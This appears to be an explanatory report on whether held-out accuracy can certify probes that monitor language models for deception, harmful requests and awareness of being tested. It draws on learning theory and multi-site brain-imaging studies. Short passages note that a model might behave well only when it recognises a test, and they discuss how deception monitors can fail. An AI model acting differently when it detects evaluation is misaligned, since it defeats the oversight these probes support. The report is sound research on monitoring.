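# Can held-out accuracy on one dataset certify a probe of an AI model? Random splits, transfer across datasets, and lessons from multi-site brain imaging

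## What a probe is and what its validation score measures

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the internal state of an AI model. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations, and a weighted sum of those numbers is often enough to separate true statements from false ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Developers usually validate a probe on a random held-out part of the dataset that supplied its training examples. In use, the probe is applied to prompts from other sources, and sometimes to a different model, so developers need to know how well the validation score predicts accuracy under those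 conditions.

A high validation score may not carry over to other data, as a case from medical imaging shows. A widely used public collection of children's chest X-rays, each labelled normal or pneumonia, is officially divided into 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size, bytes per pixel and JPEG compression tables, without the images themselves. Its balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set and 0.496 on the official test set.

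Somebody had stored or processed the two classes of training image differently, so file properties such as size predicted the label, and every random split of those images left the same pattern on both sides. A feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the property of interest is usually called a shortcut. The score of 0.992 was a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on further images prepared in the same way. The audit does not prove that any image-reading network relies on the shortcut, and several such networks still ranked the official test images well. But published studies have pooled the official parts of this collection and split them again at random, and a classifier tested that way can raise its score by using file properties as well as anatomy.

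### How researchers build a probe

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one activation vector per token, typically with thousands of entries. Anyone building a probe must choose which layer and which tokens to take vectors from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the final-layer vector at the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. Kramár and colleagues use a middle layer and, for their linear probe, average the vectors over all the tokens of the prompt.

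Call the chosen vector x. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each entry of x, and b is a constant. The most common way to find w and b is logistic regression. It squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), treats the result as the probability that the example is positive, and adjusts w and b until the training labels are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler recipe, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes among its baselines, sets w to the average activation of the deceptive examples minus the average activation of the honest ones. With either recipe, the developer then fixes a threshold, and the probe flags whatever scores above it. The language model itself stays as it was, and since it has to compute the activations anyway, the added cost is small.

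Linear probes are older than their use in safety work. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Alain and Bengio introduced them on image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes could fail on something as basic as a negated sentence.

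Truthfulness is still a common target. One probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) was trained on activations at the final token of simple statements about cities and Spanish-to-English translations, in affirmative and negated versions. Deception probes are trained instead on a model's own honest and deceptive replies, and probes for harmful requests on collections of attacks and ordinary prompts. Other probes target awareness of being tested, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 of these probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets, by subtracting average activations in deployment contexts from average activations in testing contexts.

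In all of these cases, the probe learns from labels that stand in for the property. For example, researchers can't observe whether a model is aware of being tested, so they write or collect some prompts that look like tests and some that look like real use, and label the prompts. Fitting then finds whatever direction in the activations separates the two groups.

### Random splits and the scores they give

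In the simplest form of validation, researchers withhold a random share of the dataset, fit the probe on the rest, and score it on the withheld share. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) recommends withholding 10 to 20 percent and keeping the proportion of positives about equal in both parts. Because the score from a single split depends partly on luck, many researchers use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the dataset into k equal parts (usually five or ten), fit the probe on all but one, test it on that one, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Both procedures are random-split validation, and both produce held-out accuracy in the broad sense, whatever the exact measure.

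Held-out accuracy can overstate how well a probe does even on new examples from the same dataset. If near-copies of one example land on both sides of the split, the probe can score well on them by memorization, which is why medical studies keep all of a patient's scans on the same side. Trying many layers and reporting the best test score also inflates the result, unless the layer was chosen using separate data.

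*PRISM* (2026) audited a published probe for test awareness and found that, with the released code for splitting the data, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training set. The probe's reported accuracy was 95.1 percent. A classifier that only counted the words in the same sentences, with no access to activations, reached 96.5 percent, and its strongest cues were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". When duplicates were removed and paired prompts were kept together, the word-counting classifier still reached 96.0 percent. A clean split therefore corrects the accuracy estimate but doesn't show whether the probe detects an internal state of the model or the vocabulary of the sentences.

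Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one class is larger. In the X-ray collection 62.5 percent of the official test images show pneumonia, so a classifier that always answers "pneumonia" is right 62.5 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging two rates:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of positive examples the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of negative examples it does not flag. The classifier that always predicts "pneumonia" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

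Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. For example, a probe might give two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

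An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones, and at 0 it ranks every negative example above every positive one. Such a probe still carries information, because reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* explains for any single-score classifier. But someone running a monitor would need labelled examples from the new setting to find out that the sign has to change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which the average AUROC outside the probes' own domain fell to 0.376 across four models.

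Still, a low AUROC is not always a real reversal. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) scored 2,000 random directions on a small, highly structured set of examples, and at one layer the middle 95 percent of them ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The paper's actual probe scored 0.18 and 0.22 at two other layers. Both scores were within the range that random directions produced at those layers, even though they look like striking reversals. On small sets, researchers should compare a probe's AUROC with those of random directions before interpreting it.

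### Testing on a different dataset

A cross-dataset transfer test fits the probe on one dataset, the source, and scores it on another, the target, without retraining. In a strict test, the threshold stays fixed along with w and b. In the X-ray audit, one image-reading network had an AUROC of 0.974 on the official test images. With a threshold chosen on validation images from the training pool, it caught 99.6 percent of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 62.6 percent of the healthy children, for a balanced accuracy of 0.811. AUROC measures only how well the network ranks the images, so a transfer study that reports AUROC alone would miss this kind of failure.

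One source and one target make for a thin test, since the target may happen to be easy. Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses a whole collection. With datasets D₁ to D_K, the researcher fits a probe on all of them except Dᵢ, scores it on Dᵢ, and repeats for every i. In Fomin's notation,

LODOᵢ = Metric(f_{D∖Dᵢ}, Dᵢ)

where f_{D∖Dᵢ} is the probe fitted without Dᵢ. Brain-imaging researchers use the same procedure with scanning centres in place of datasets and call it leave-one-site-out.

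Fomin gathered 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples, and merged two of them because they shared identical system prompts. Holding out one while training on the other would have amounted to a random split. Of the remaining 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. AUROC compares pairs of examples from different classes, so it can't be computed for a dataset with only one class. Fomin therefore also reports figures pooled over all the held-out predictions.

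Those one-class datasets also explain why random splits can make a probe look much better than it is. If every email in the collection comes from a harmless source, a probe can label emails correctly just by recognising their format, and this works equally well on any random test set from the same collection. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage, at least when the held-out dataset does not share its format with others of the same class.

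### Sites, scanners and people

Psychiatric brain imaging met this difficulty when researchers pooled scans from several sites, because one hospital rarely sees enough patients. Each site has its own scanner and settings and recruits its own people. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) studied 805 participants from nine sites in Japan. All 65 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder came from a single site, which had the only Philips scanner and contributed no patients with any other disorder. A classifier meant to tell these patients from patients with other disorders could therefore score perfectly by recognising the scanner. Yamashita and colleagues distinguish measurement bias, the differences between sites that come from scanners and settings, from sampling bias, the differences that come from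 which people each site recruited. Harmonisation adjusts the data to remove differences between sites. Ideally it removes only measurement bias, because the differences between people may include the illness under study. Ordinary pooled data do not show which differences are which, so Yamashita and colleagues separated them using volunteers who were each scanned at every site.

A prompt dataset mixes things in much the same way. The people who build it choose how the prompts are written (a template, a typical length, a multiple-choice layout) and which cases to include, such as which kinds of lie or attack. The writing corresponds to the scanner, and the choice of cases corresponds to recruitment. A difference that comes from the writing, or from how researchers extract the activations, is a presentation artefact. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) gives an example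 of the mixture. At every layer the researchers tried, a standard probe for test awareness classified more than 94 percent of deployment prompts as tests when those prompts had the format of a benchmark.

The analogy with brain imaging is imperfect because rewording a request can change whether it is a lie or an attack, while changing a scanner setting never makes a healthy person ill. Brain imaging researchers can isolate a scanner's effect by scanning the same person twice, but researchers testing a probe will sometimes have to argue about what a request means to separate its presentation from its content.

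### What it would take to certify a probe

In this report, certifying a probe means justifying a claim with three parts, each of which a tester could try to refute: a bound on the probe's error, the range of prompts the bound covers, and the range of models it covers. A complete claim might read: "This probe misses at most 5 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks and flags at most 1 percent of other requests, for English prompts of any length, on this model and on later versions fine-tuned from it."

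A held-out score bounds a probe's error only under narrow conditions. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe's performance as a function of four things: the probe, the model whose activations it reads, the dataset used for probing, and the data on which that model was trained. Papers tend to report the score and leave the other terms to the methods section. With enough independent test examples, a random split can give a tight confidence interval for error on further examples from the same dataset, run through the same model. It doesn't establish which other prompts or models the result covers, so a reader who treats a score of 0.99 as a property of the probe is assuming that range without evidence. Whether any amount of data from a single source could supply that evidence is a question for learning theory.

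A description of the prompts a probe will be used on has to include how common the positive cases are. Varoquaux and Colliot give the example of a medical test with 99 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, which is a balanced accuracy of 94.5 percent. If one person in a thousand has the disease, only about 1 percent of those who test positive are ill. The same problem arises when a probe monitors a public chatbot for rare attacks. The probe could keep the sensitivity and specificity it had on a validation set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and nearly all of its alarms would still be false.

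The probe's weight vector w has one weight for each entry of one model's activation vector. A model with longer or shorter vectors cannot use the probe without some translation between the two. The probe will still return a score for every prompt on a retrained version of the same model, but the old test set contains no activations from that version.

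## What can be proved from a single dataset

A random split does support one firm guarantee. Suppose a developer fixes a probe, draws n labelled examples independently from some source of prompts, and counts how often the probe is wrong. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved a limit on how far such a count can stray from its expected value. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their lecture notes,

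P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 when n is 1,000. A probe that gets 90 percent of 1,000 independent examples right therefore has a true accuracy between 85.7 and 94.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The formula does not use the probe's accuracy, so it gives a wider margin than necessary for very good probes. Near 99 percent accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 examples is only about 0.3 percentage points.

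The inequality applies to a single probe chosen before anyone looks at the test examples. If the developer tries a probe at each of 80 layers and reports the best, the chance that at least one estimate is far off can be up to 80 times as large. Lecture notes from Princeton University derive the correction, which is to multiply the right-hand side by the number of candidates. For 80 layers, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

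The guarantee holds only for new samples from "exactly the same distribution as the training set" (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*). It also requires the examples to be independent, and in many prompt datasets they aren't.

### Templates, pairs and near-copies

Researchers often write prompts in families: one template filled with many nouns, several questions about one person, a sentence and its counterpart with the opposite label. Related test examples carry less information than their number suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on the statistics of language-model tests, treats such families as clusters, and if the scores within a cluster always move together, each cluster counts as a single observation. For the cases in between, survey statisticians use the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

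design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Take 1,000 test prompts built from 50 templates, 20 prompts to each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the 1,000 prompts are worth about 95 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth 50, and Hoeffding's margin is 19 points instead of 4.3.

Families with members in both the training and test sets also bias the score itself. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC close to 1.0 on a control comparison designed to be uninformative. It scored this high because short and templated replies had produced nearly identical activation vectors.

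A random split can also bias accuracy downward. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used a dataset of paired near-copies with opposite labels. When the rows were split at random, a probe at layer 8 scored 24.4 percent on the test set, far below chance, because each test row resembled a training row with the other label. When the split kept both members of each pair in the same set, accuracy at that layer was 56 percent.

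The usual fix is to split by family, so that related examples stay together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps each of its 340 template contexts within one fold, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both members of a pair on the same side of the split, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) splits its questions about scientists by person. The score then estimates accuracy on new templates or new people of the same kind. As in the *PRISM* audit, grouping does not remove patterns that run through the whole dataset. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), for example, word counts alone still predicted the test label with an AUROC of 0.993.

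### A probe with two coordinates

A simple example shows the effect such a pattern can have. Each activation vector has two entries, c and a, and the label y is +1 or −1 equally often. The entry c carries the concept and is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The entry a carries a presentation artefact, such as which of two templates the prompt uses. It is normally distributed with mean 2s and variance 1, where s is +1 for one template and −1 for the other. Given y and s, the two entries are independent. In the source dataset, the researchers used one template for each class, so s = y for every example.

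The best probe for the source weights each entry by how strongly its mean moves with the label:

score = c + 2a

with a threshold of zero. For a positive source example the score has mean 1 + 2·2 = 5 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. It lands above zero with probability Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) = 0.987, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Negative examples give the same figure by symmetry, so the probe's accuracy on new source examples is 98.7 percent.

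If the probe stays fixed but the templates in the target dataset have swapped classes, so that s = −y, a positive example's score has mean 1 − 4 = −3 and the same variance, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3/√5), or 9.0 percent. If the template is unrelated to the label, half of the target examples behave as in the source and half as in the swapped case, so accuracy averages 53.9 percent. A probe that uses c alone has accuracy Φ(1), or 84.1 percent, however the templates relate to the label.

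| Target | c + 2a | a alone | c alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = y, as in the source | 98.7% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| s independent of y | 53.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| s = −y | 9.0% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

Anyone who picks a probe by held-out accuracy will reject the only one that works in all three targets. The c + 2a probe is better only when the template matches the label in more than about 84 percent of target examples.

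A classifier can learn to rely on an artefact even when the concept coordinate is strong enough to separate the classes by itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy tasks, where one would expect them to succeed. The classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two separate skews that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

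The example also proves that source data cannot determine target accuracy or, in statistical terms, that target accuracy is not identifiable from the source. The source distribution is identical in all three rows of the table, so any procedure that uses only source data, such as cross-validation or a bootstrap, returns the same answer in all three (or the same distribution of answers, if it involves chance). But the correct answers are 98.7, 53.9 and 9.0 percent, and any single number is at least 44 points away from the first or the last. More source data narrows the confidence interval around 98.7 but does not reduce this error.

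Unlabelled prompts from the target can reveal that the activations have changed, but not what has happened to the labels. The two entries share a sign in 83 percent of source examples but in only 17 percent of examples from the swapped target, so a developer who collected activations there would notice the change. Both entries follow the label in the source, however, so the developer could not tell from the data which is the concept and which is the artefact. Taking a rather than c as the concept flips every label on the new prompts, which raises the probe's accuracy on them from 9.0 percent to 91.0 percent.

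Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some further assumption determines the probability of each label for each target input. This is true even if one knows the entire source distribution and the entire distribution of unlabelled target inputs.

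### A bound on target error

Learning theory does offer a bound, at the price of such assumptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show that for every classifier h in a class H, such as the class of all linear probes,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

The source error is what a random split estimates, and it needs only labelled source data.

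The quantity d is a divergence between the source and target inputs. Any two probes disagree on some fraction of source prompts and some fraction of target prompts, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of probes in the class H. Estimating d requires target prompts but not their labels. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence.

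The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single probe in H achieves. If no probe does well on both datasets, λ is large, and a good source score implies little about the target. Computing λ requires target labels, which the developer lacks. Most of the bounds tabulated in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a similar term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

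Every term of the bound can be computed for the swapped target in the two-coordinate example. The source error is 0.013. Disagreement changes most between the probe that uses c alone and the one that uses a alone, rising from 17 to 83 percent of prompts, so ½d is 0.652. The best joint classifier is the concept-only probe, which is wrong on 15.9 percent of each dataset, so λ is 0.317. The three terms sum to 0.982, and the true target error is 0.910. The bound therefore holds, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 1.8 percent.

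The bound is looser for real probes, because the divergence has to be estimated from samples. The finite-sample version of the theorem adds a correction that grows with the number of entries in the activation vector. For vectors of 4,096 entries, bringing that correction below 0.1 would take more than 200 million unlabelled prompts from each dataset. The bound is more useful as a list of conditions that must hold than as a number for a safety case.

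Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a cleverer learning method could not avoid these terms. They consider a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and three assumptions: the inputs have a small divergence, some classifier does well on both datasets (small λ), and each input has the same label probabilities in both (covariate shift). Small divergence and small λ together are enough for the learner to do well on the target, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

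One construction spaces points evenly along a line. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered ones. Any threshold on the line divides the two sets in almost the same proportions. No point belongs to both sets, so the covariate-shift assumption holds trivially, whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. The learner receives identical data in both cases, so its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, and in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

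Activation vectors are much like those points. They have thousands of entries, so the same vector hardly ever appears in two datasets, and any labels a researcher observes will be consistent with covariate shift. The researcher can therefore safely assume covariate shift, but can prove very little from it.

### Three kinds of shift

What a developer can do about a changed target depends on what has changed.

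In a shift of inputs, the mixture of prompts changes but the label probabilities for each activation vector stay the same. If a deployment brings more borderline requests than the validation set did, accuracy would fall even if the probe doesn't rely on a shortcut. This is the easiest kind of shift to handle. Garg and colleagues note that if the source contains every kind of input found in the target, one can estimate target error by weighting each source example by its kind's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.

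When the link between artefact and label shifts, the label keeps its meaning but no longer correlates with the template, length or wording, as in the lower rows of the table. A probe that works on both datasets may well exist, but the score on the source dataset doesn't help find it.

The label can also mean different things in different datasets. One team might label every false statement deceptive, while another labels only those the model has the information to reject. Suppose two datasets contain the same prompts but disagree on 10 percent of the labels. Any classifier's error rates on the two datasets then sum to at least 10 percent, so λ is at least 0.10 however good the probe is.

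We can't sort targets into these kinds from data alone. Tian's (2024) lecture notes on transfer learning split a related bound into a term for covariate shift and a term for "posterior drift", a change in the function from inputs to labels. A broken artefact and a redefined label both contribute to the posterior-drift term, and separating them takes a judgement about what the label was supposed to mean. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the same source distribution and target inputs can be explained by either covariate shift or a change in how common each label is. The classifier's target error differs between the two explanations, so any method that estimates it correctly under one will be wrong under the other.

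### Accuracy on the line

The proofs so far concern what could happen, and transfer between actual datasets might be more predictable. The best evidence that it often is comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They plotted each model's accuracy on a random test set from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on a different dataset. When they rescaled both axes, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested on a later reconstruction of it, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4 percent. Accuracy usually dropped on the new dataset, but by a predictable amount, and the models that scored best on the source data also scored best on the new data.

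Using such a line requires testing at least a few models on labelled target data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the trend is strong, the rate at which two networks agree with each other follows the same line. Since measuring agreement requires no labels, the line can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, one of which closely resembles the scanner problem. In a collection of breast-tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital, largely because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Agreement between networks also lost its linear trend on these slides.

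The two-coordinate example shows that the line can even slope downward. For probes of the form c + ka, increasing k from 0 to 1 to 2 raises source accuracy from 84.1 to 98.3 to 98.7 percent but lowers accuracy on the swapped target from 84.1 to 24.0 to 9.0 percent.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, have since found the same inversion on several real datasets. They warn that studies that select models by source accuracy will miss the ones that transfer best. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images in the style of CIFAR-10 on which models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to do worse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled data together with nuisance features can destroy the positive trend.

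The most damaging result for the optimistic reading is that a positive correlation between source and target accuracy can hide a negative one within much of the target data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard target datasets for large subsets on which models with better source accuracy had worse target accuracy. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, more than 70 percent of the images. In a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, about half of the target examples formed a subset with a negative correlation. A search for such subsets will tend to find some, but the researchers used different models for the search and for the final test. Random subsets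 kept the strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified examples showed a weak one.

I think the evidence implies that a probe developer can take less comfort from the original lines than the fit suggests, because the fit depends on which shifts the benchmarks contain.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes reliance on a spurious feature. They show that when those conditions hold, models' accuracies on the source and target data lose the strong positive correlation known as accuracy on the line. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show this correlation, which suggests that the spurious feature in those benchmarks still helps predict the label in the target data.

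Methods that estimate target accuracy without labels have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues' method learns a confidence threshold on source data and counts how many target examples exceed it. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this type and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong spurious correlation, but not on subgroups without one.

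### When a held-out score carries over

Nobody deploys a probe on an arbitrary target, and if the target resembles the source dataset, held-out accuracy on the source is informative. It is also usually the easiest evidence to get. However, whether the target resembles the source is a factual question, and the held-out score provides no evidence that it does.

The cleanest way to ensure that the source and target distributions are the same is to draw validation prompts at random from the traffic the probe will monitor, then label them. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly until the traffic changes. About 740 independent labelled prompts are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Estimating the share of attacks the probe misses with the same precision takes about 740 actual attacks, however, and these may be rare and hard to recognise in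 public traffic.

Without target labels, a developer can still train a classifier to separate source activations from target activations. If a capable classifier fails, that is evidence that the divergence is small. This test does not measure λ, so the developer also has to check that the label means the same thing in both datasets. Comparing the two sets of labelling instructions would be a start.

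A third option is to break the link between artefact and label within the source dataset. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) does this for brain imaging by selecting test sets in which the label and the confound are independent. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, so a classifier can appear to detect disease when it is detecting head motion. On such a test set, the c + 2a probe would score 53.9 percent, which would expose the problem before deployment. But the method needs prompts in which template and label disagree, and the source dataset in this example has none, so the researchers would have to write new ones. It also covers only the artefacts that somebody thought to record.

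To make a claim about future datasets, the developer must assume that the known datasets are a random sample from the same population. The n in Hoeffding's formula then becomes the number of datasets.

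## Brain-imaging studies that change only how the data are split

Collections of psychiatric brain scans usually record where each person was scanned, so researchers can measure how much a random split overstates accuracy at a new site. They keep the same scans, labels and classifier, and change only which people go into a test fold together. If accuracy falls when they hold out whole sites, part of the random-split score depended on having training examples from the same sites.

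### Two ways of dividing the depression data

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) pooled measurements from 5,365 people in 30 cohorts, of whom 2,288 were patients with major depression and 3,077 were healthy volunteers. Each person's data consisted of the thickness and surface area of 68 regions of the cortex and the volumes of 16 deeper structures, 152 numbers in all. The team divided these people into ten folds in two ways. In the first, every site contributed people to all the folds, and the folds had similar ages and proportions of women. In the second, everyone from a given site went into the same fold, so the classifier was always tested on sites absent from its training data.

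All eight kinds of classifier had a balanced accuracy between 60.9 and 63.9 percent with mixed sites, but only between 50.2 and 52.7 percent, close to guessing, with whole sites held out. The team had expected harmonisation to help, and applied ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each measurement at every site. The mixed-site scores fell to between 50.7 and 52.9 percent, and the whole-site scores barely changed.

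The cohort counts suggest that the extra ten points came from recognising the site, which helps to guess the diagnosis. Four cohorts contributed only patients, while patients made up just 25 percent of the largest cohort. A rule could ignore the brain images and label everyone "depressed" at sites where the share of patients is above the overall 42.6 percent, and everyone else "healthy". On these counts, its balanced accuracy would be 67.0 percent, higher than that of any of the eight classifiers.

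Belov and colleagues tested this explanation by equalising the numbers of patients and volunteers within each site, leaving out sites without volunteers, and mixing the sites as before. Accuracy fell from 61 to 53 percent. The smaller dataset could explain some of the drop, but probably not much, because, judging from the counts, about 3,400 people could have remained.

The study's highest score, 71.6 percent, came from a subgroup analysis that used the mixed split to compare volunteers with patients taking antidepressants. With whole sites held out, the same comparison scored 56.0 percent. A researcher who had run only the mixed split might have concluded that depression is easier to detect in brain scans when patients are medicated.

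Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with finer measurements in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*. They measured cortical thickness, curvature and the depth of the brain's folds at about 75,500 points in each of 7,012 people (2,772 of them patients) from 31 sites. Their two classifiers were a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does, and DenseNet, a deep network for images. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

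| Study and classifier | Mixed sites | Mixed sites, ComBat | Whole sites held out | Whole sites held out, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, linear SVM | 61.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| Belov and colleagues, non-linear SVM | 63.9 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, linear SVM | 55.1 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, DenseNet | 57.8 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 50.8 |

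The gap is smaller in the follow-up, but DenseNet kept most of its mixed-site advantage after ComBat. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues suspect that non-linear differences between sites remained after the correction. When they equalised the share of patients within each site, both classifiers fell close to chance, which supports this explanation. Chyzhyk and colleagues point out that removing a confound before fitting can push accuracy below chance, so the linear SVM's 47.8 percent need not reflect anything about depression.

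Depression may be an extreme case, because these measurements seem to contain very little signal that could transfer. When Belov and colleagues trained and tested within one large site at a time, accuracy was only 50 to 55 percent. The drop from 62 to 51 percent therefore seems to come from losing a shortcut rather than from a working detector failing.

### How well a left-out site predicts a new one

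A whole-site split gives a lower score. Esteban, Birman and colleagues (2017), in *MRIQC*, could check whether that score is also a more accurate forecast, because they had a second collection of scans that they did not use in training. Their classifier uses 64 measures of noise, contrast and blur to predict whether an expert would reject a brain scan for poor quality. They trained it on 1,101 scans from the 17 sites of ABIDE, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, and applied it to the second collection, 265 scans from two other sites.

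Random ten-fold cross-validation gave an accuracy of 83.8 percent, and leave-one-site-out cross-validation gave 76.0 percent. Accuracy on the new scans was about 76 percent, so the random split overstated it by about eight points, while the leave-one-site-out estimate was within one point.

The averages matched that closely partly by luck. Accuracy varied across the left-out sites with a standard deviation of 16.8 points, so the average over 17 sites has a standard error of about 4 points, even if the sites are a random sample of all sites. The classifier also caught only 21 of the 75 bad scans, a serious failure that the matching averages don't show. An expert had accepted 72 percent of the new scans, so a rule that accepts every scan would have been 72 percent accurate.

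Esteban and colleagues looked at the bad scans the classifier had missed and found a ghosting artefact, a faint, displaced copy of part of the image. It appeared in about 18 percent of the new scans and in none of the training scans. When the scans with this artefact were excluded, accuracy rose to 87 percent, and the share of bad scans caught rose from 28 to 46 percent. Leave-one-site-out testing can only measure how well a classifier handles the kinds of fault that occur somewhere in the collection.

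The study also addresses a concern about the depression benchmark. Belov and colleagues held out whole sites for the final test but chose each classifier's settings using random splits of the training data, which might favour settings that exploit site differences. Esteban and colleagues tried choosing settings with random splits and with whole-site splits, and the leave-one-site-out accuracy was similar, at 76.0 percent and 75.2 percent respectively.

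### Accuracy and distance from the training group

A split by site treats every new site as equally new, although some sites recruit people much like those in the training set and others do not. Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022), in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, put a number on the difference. They began with a propensity score π, the estimated probability that a person has the diagnosis, given only age, sex and scanning site:

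log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·sex + β₃·site

In practice, site needs one coefficient for each site beyond the first. The score does not use the brain scans. People with similar scores tend to have similar backgrounds, but two people with different backgrounds can also have the same score, such as a younger boy at one site and an older boy at another.

Next, they paired each autistic person with a non-autistic person who had nearly the same score, and discarded anyone without a close match. This left 290 people from four sites in ABIDE and 126 people from three sites in the Healthy Brain Network (HBN), whose participants are about 12 years old on average. They ranked the pairs by score and divided the ranking into ten equal strata, each with as many autistic as non-autistic people. The classifier was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which many probes also use. Its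 inputs were the 4,950 pairwise correlations in activity among 100 brain regions.

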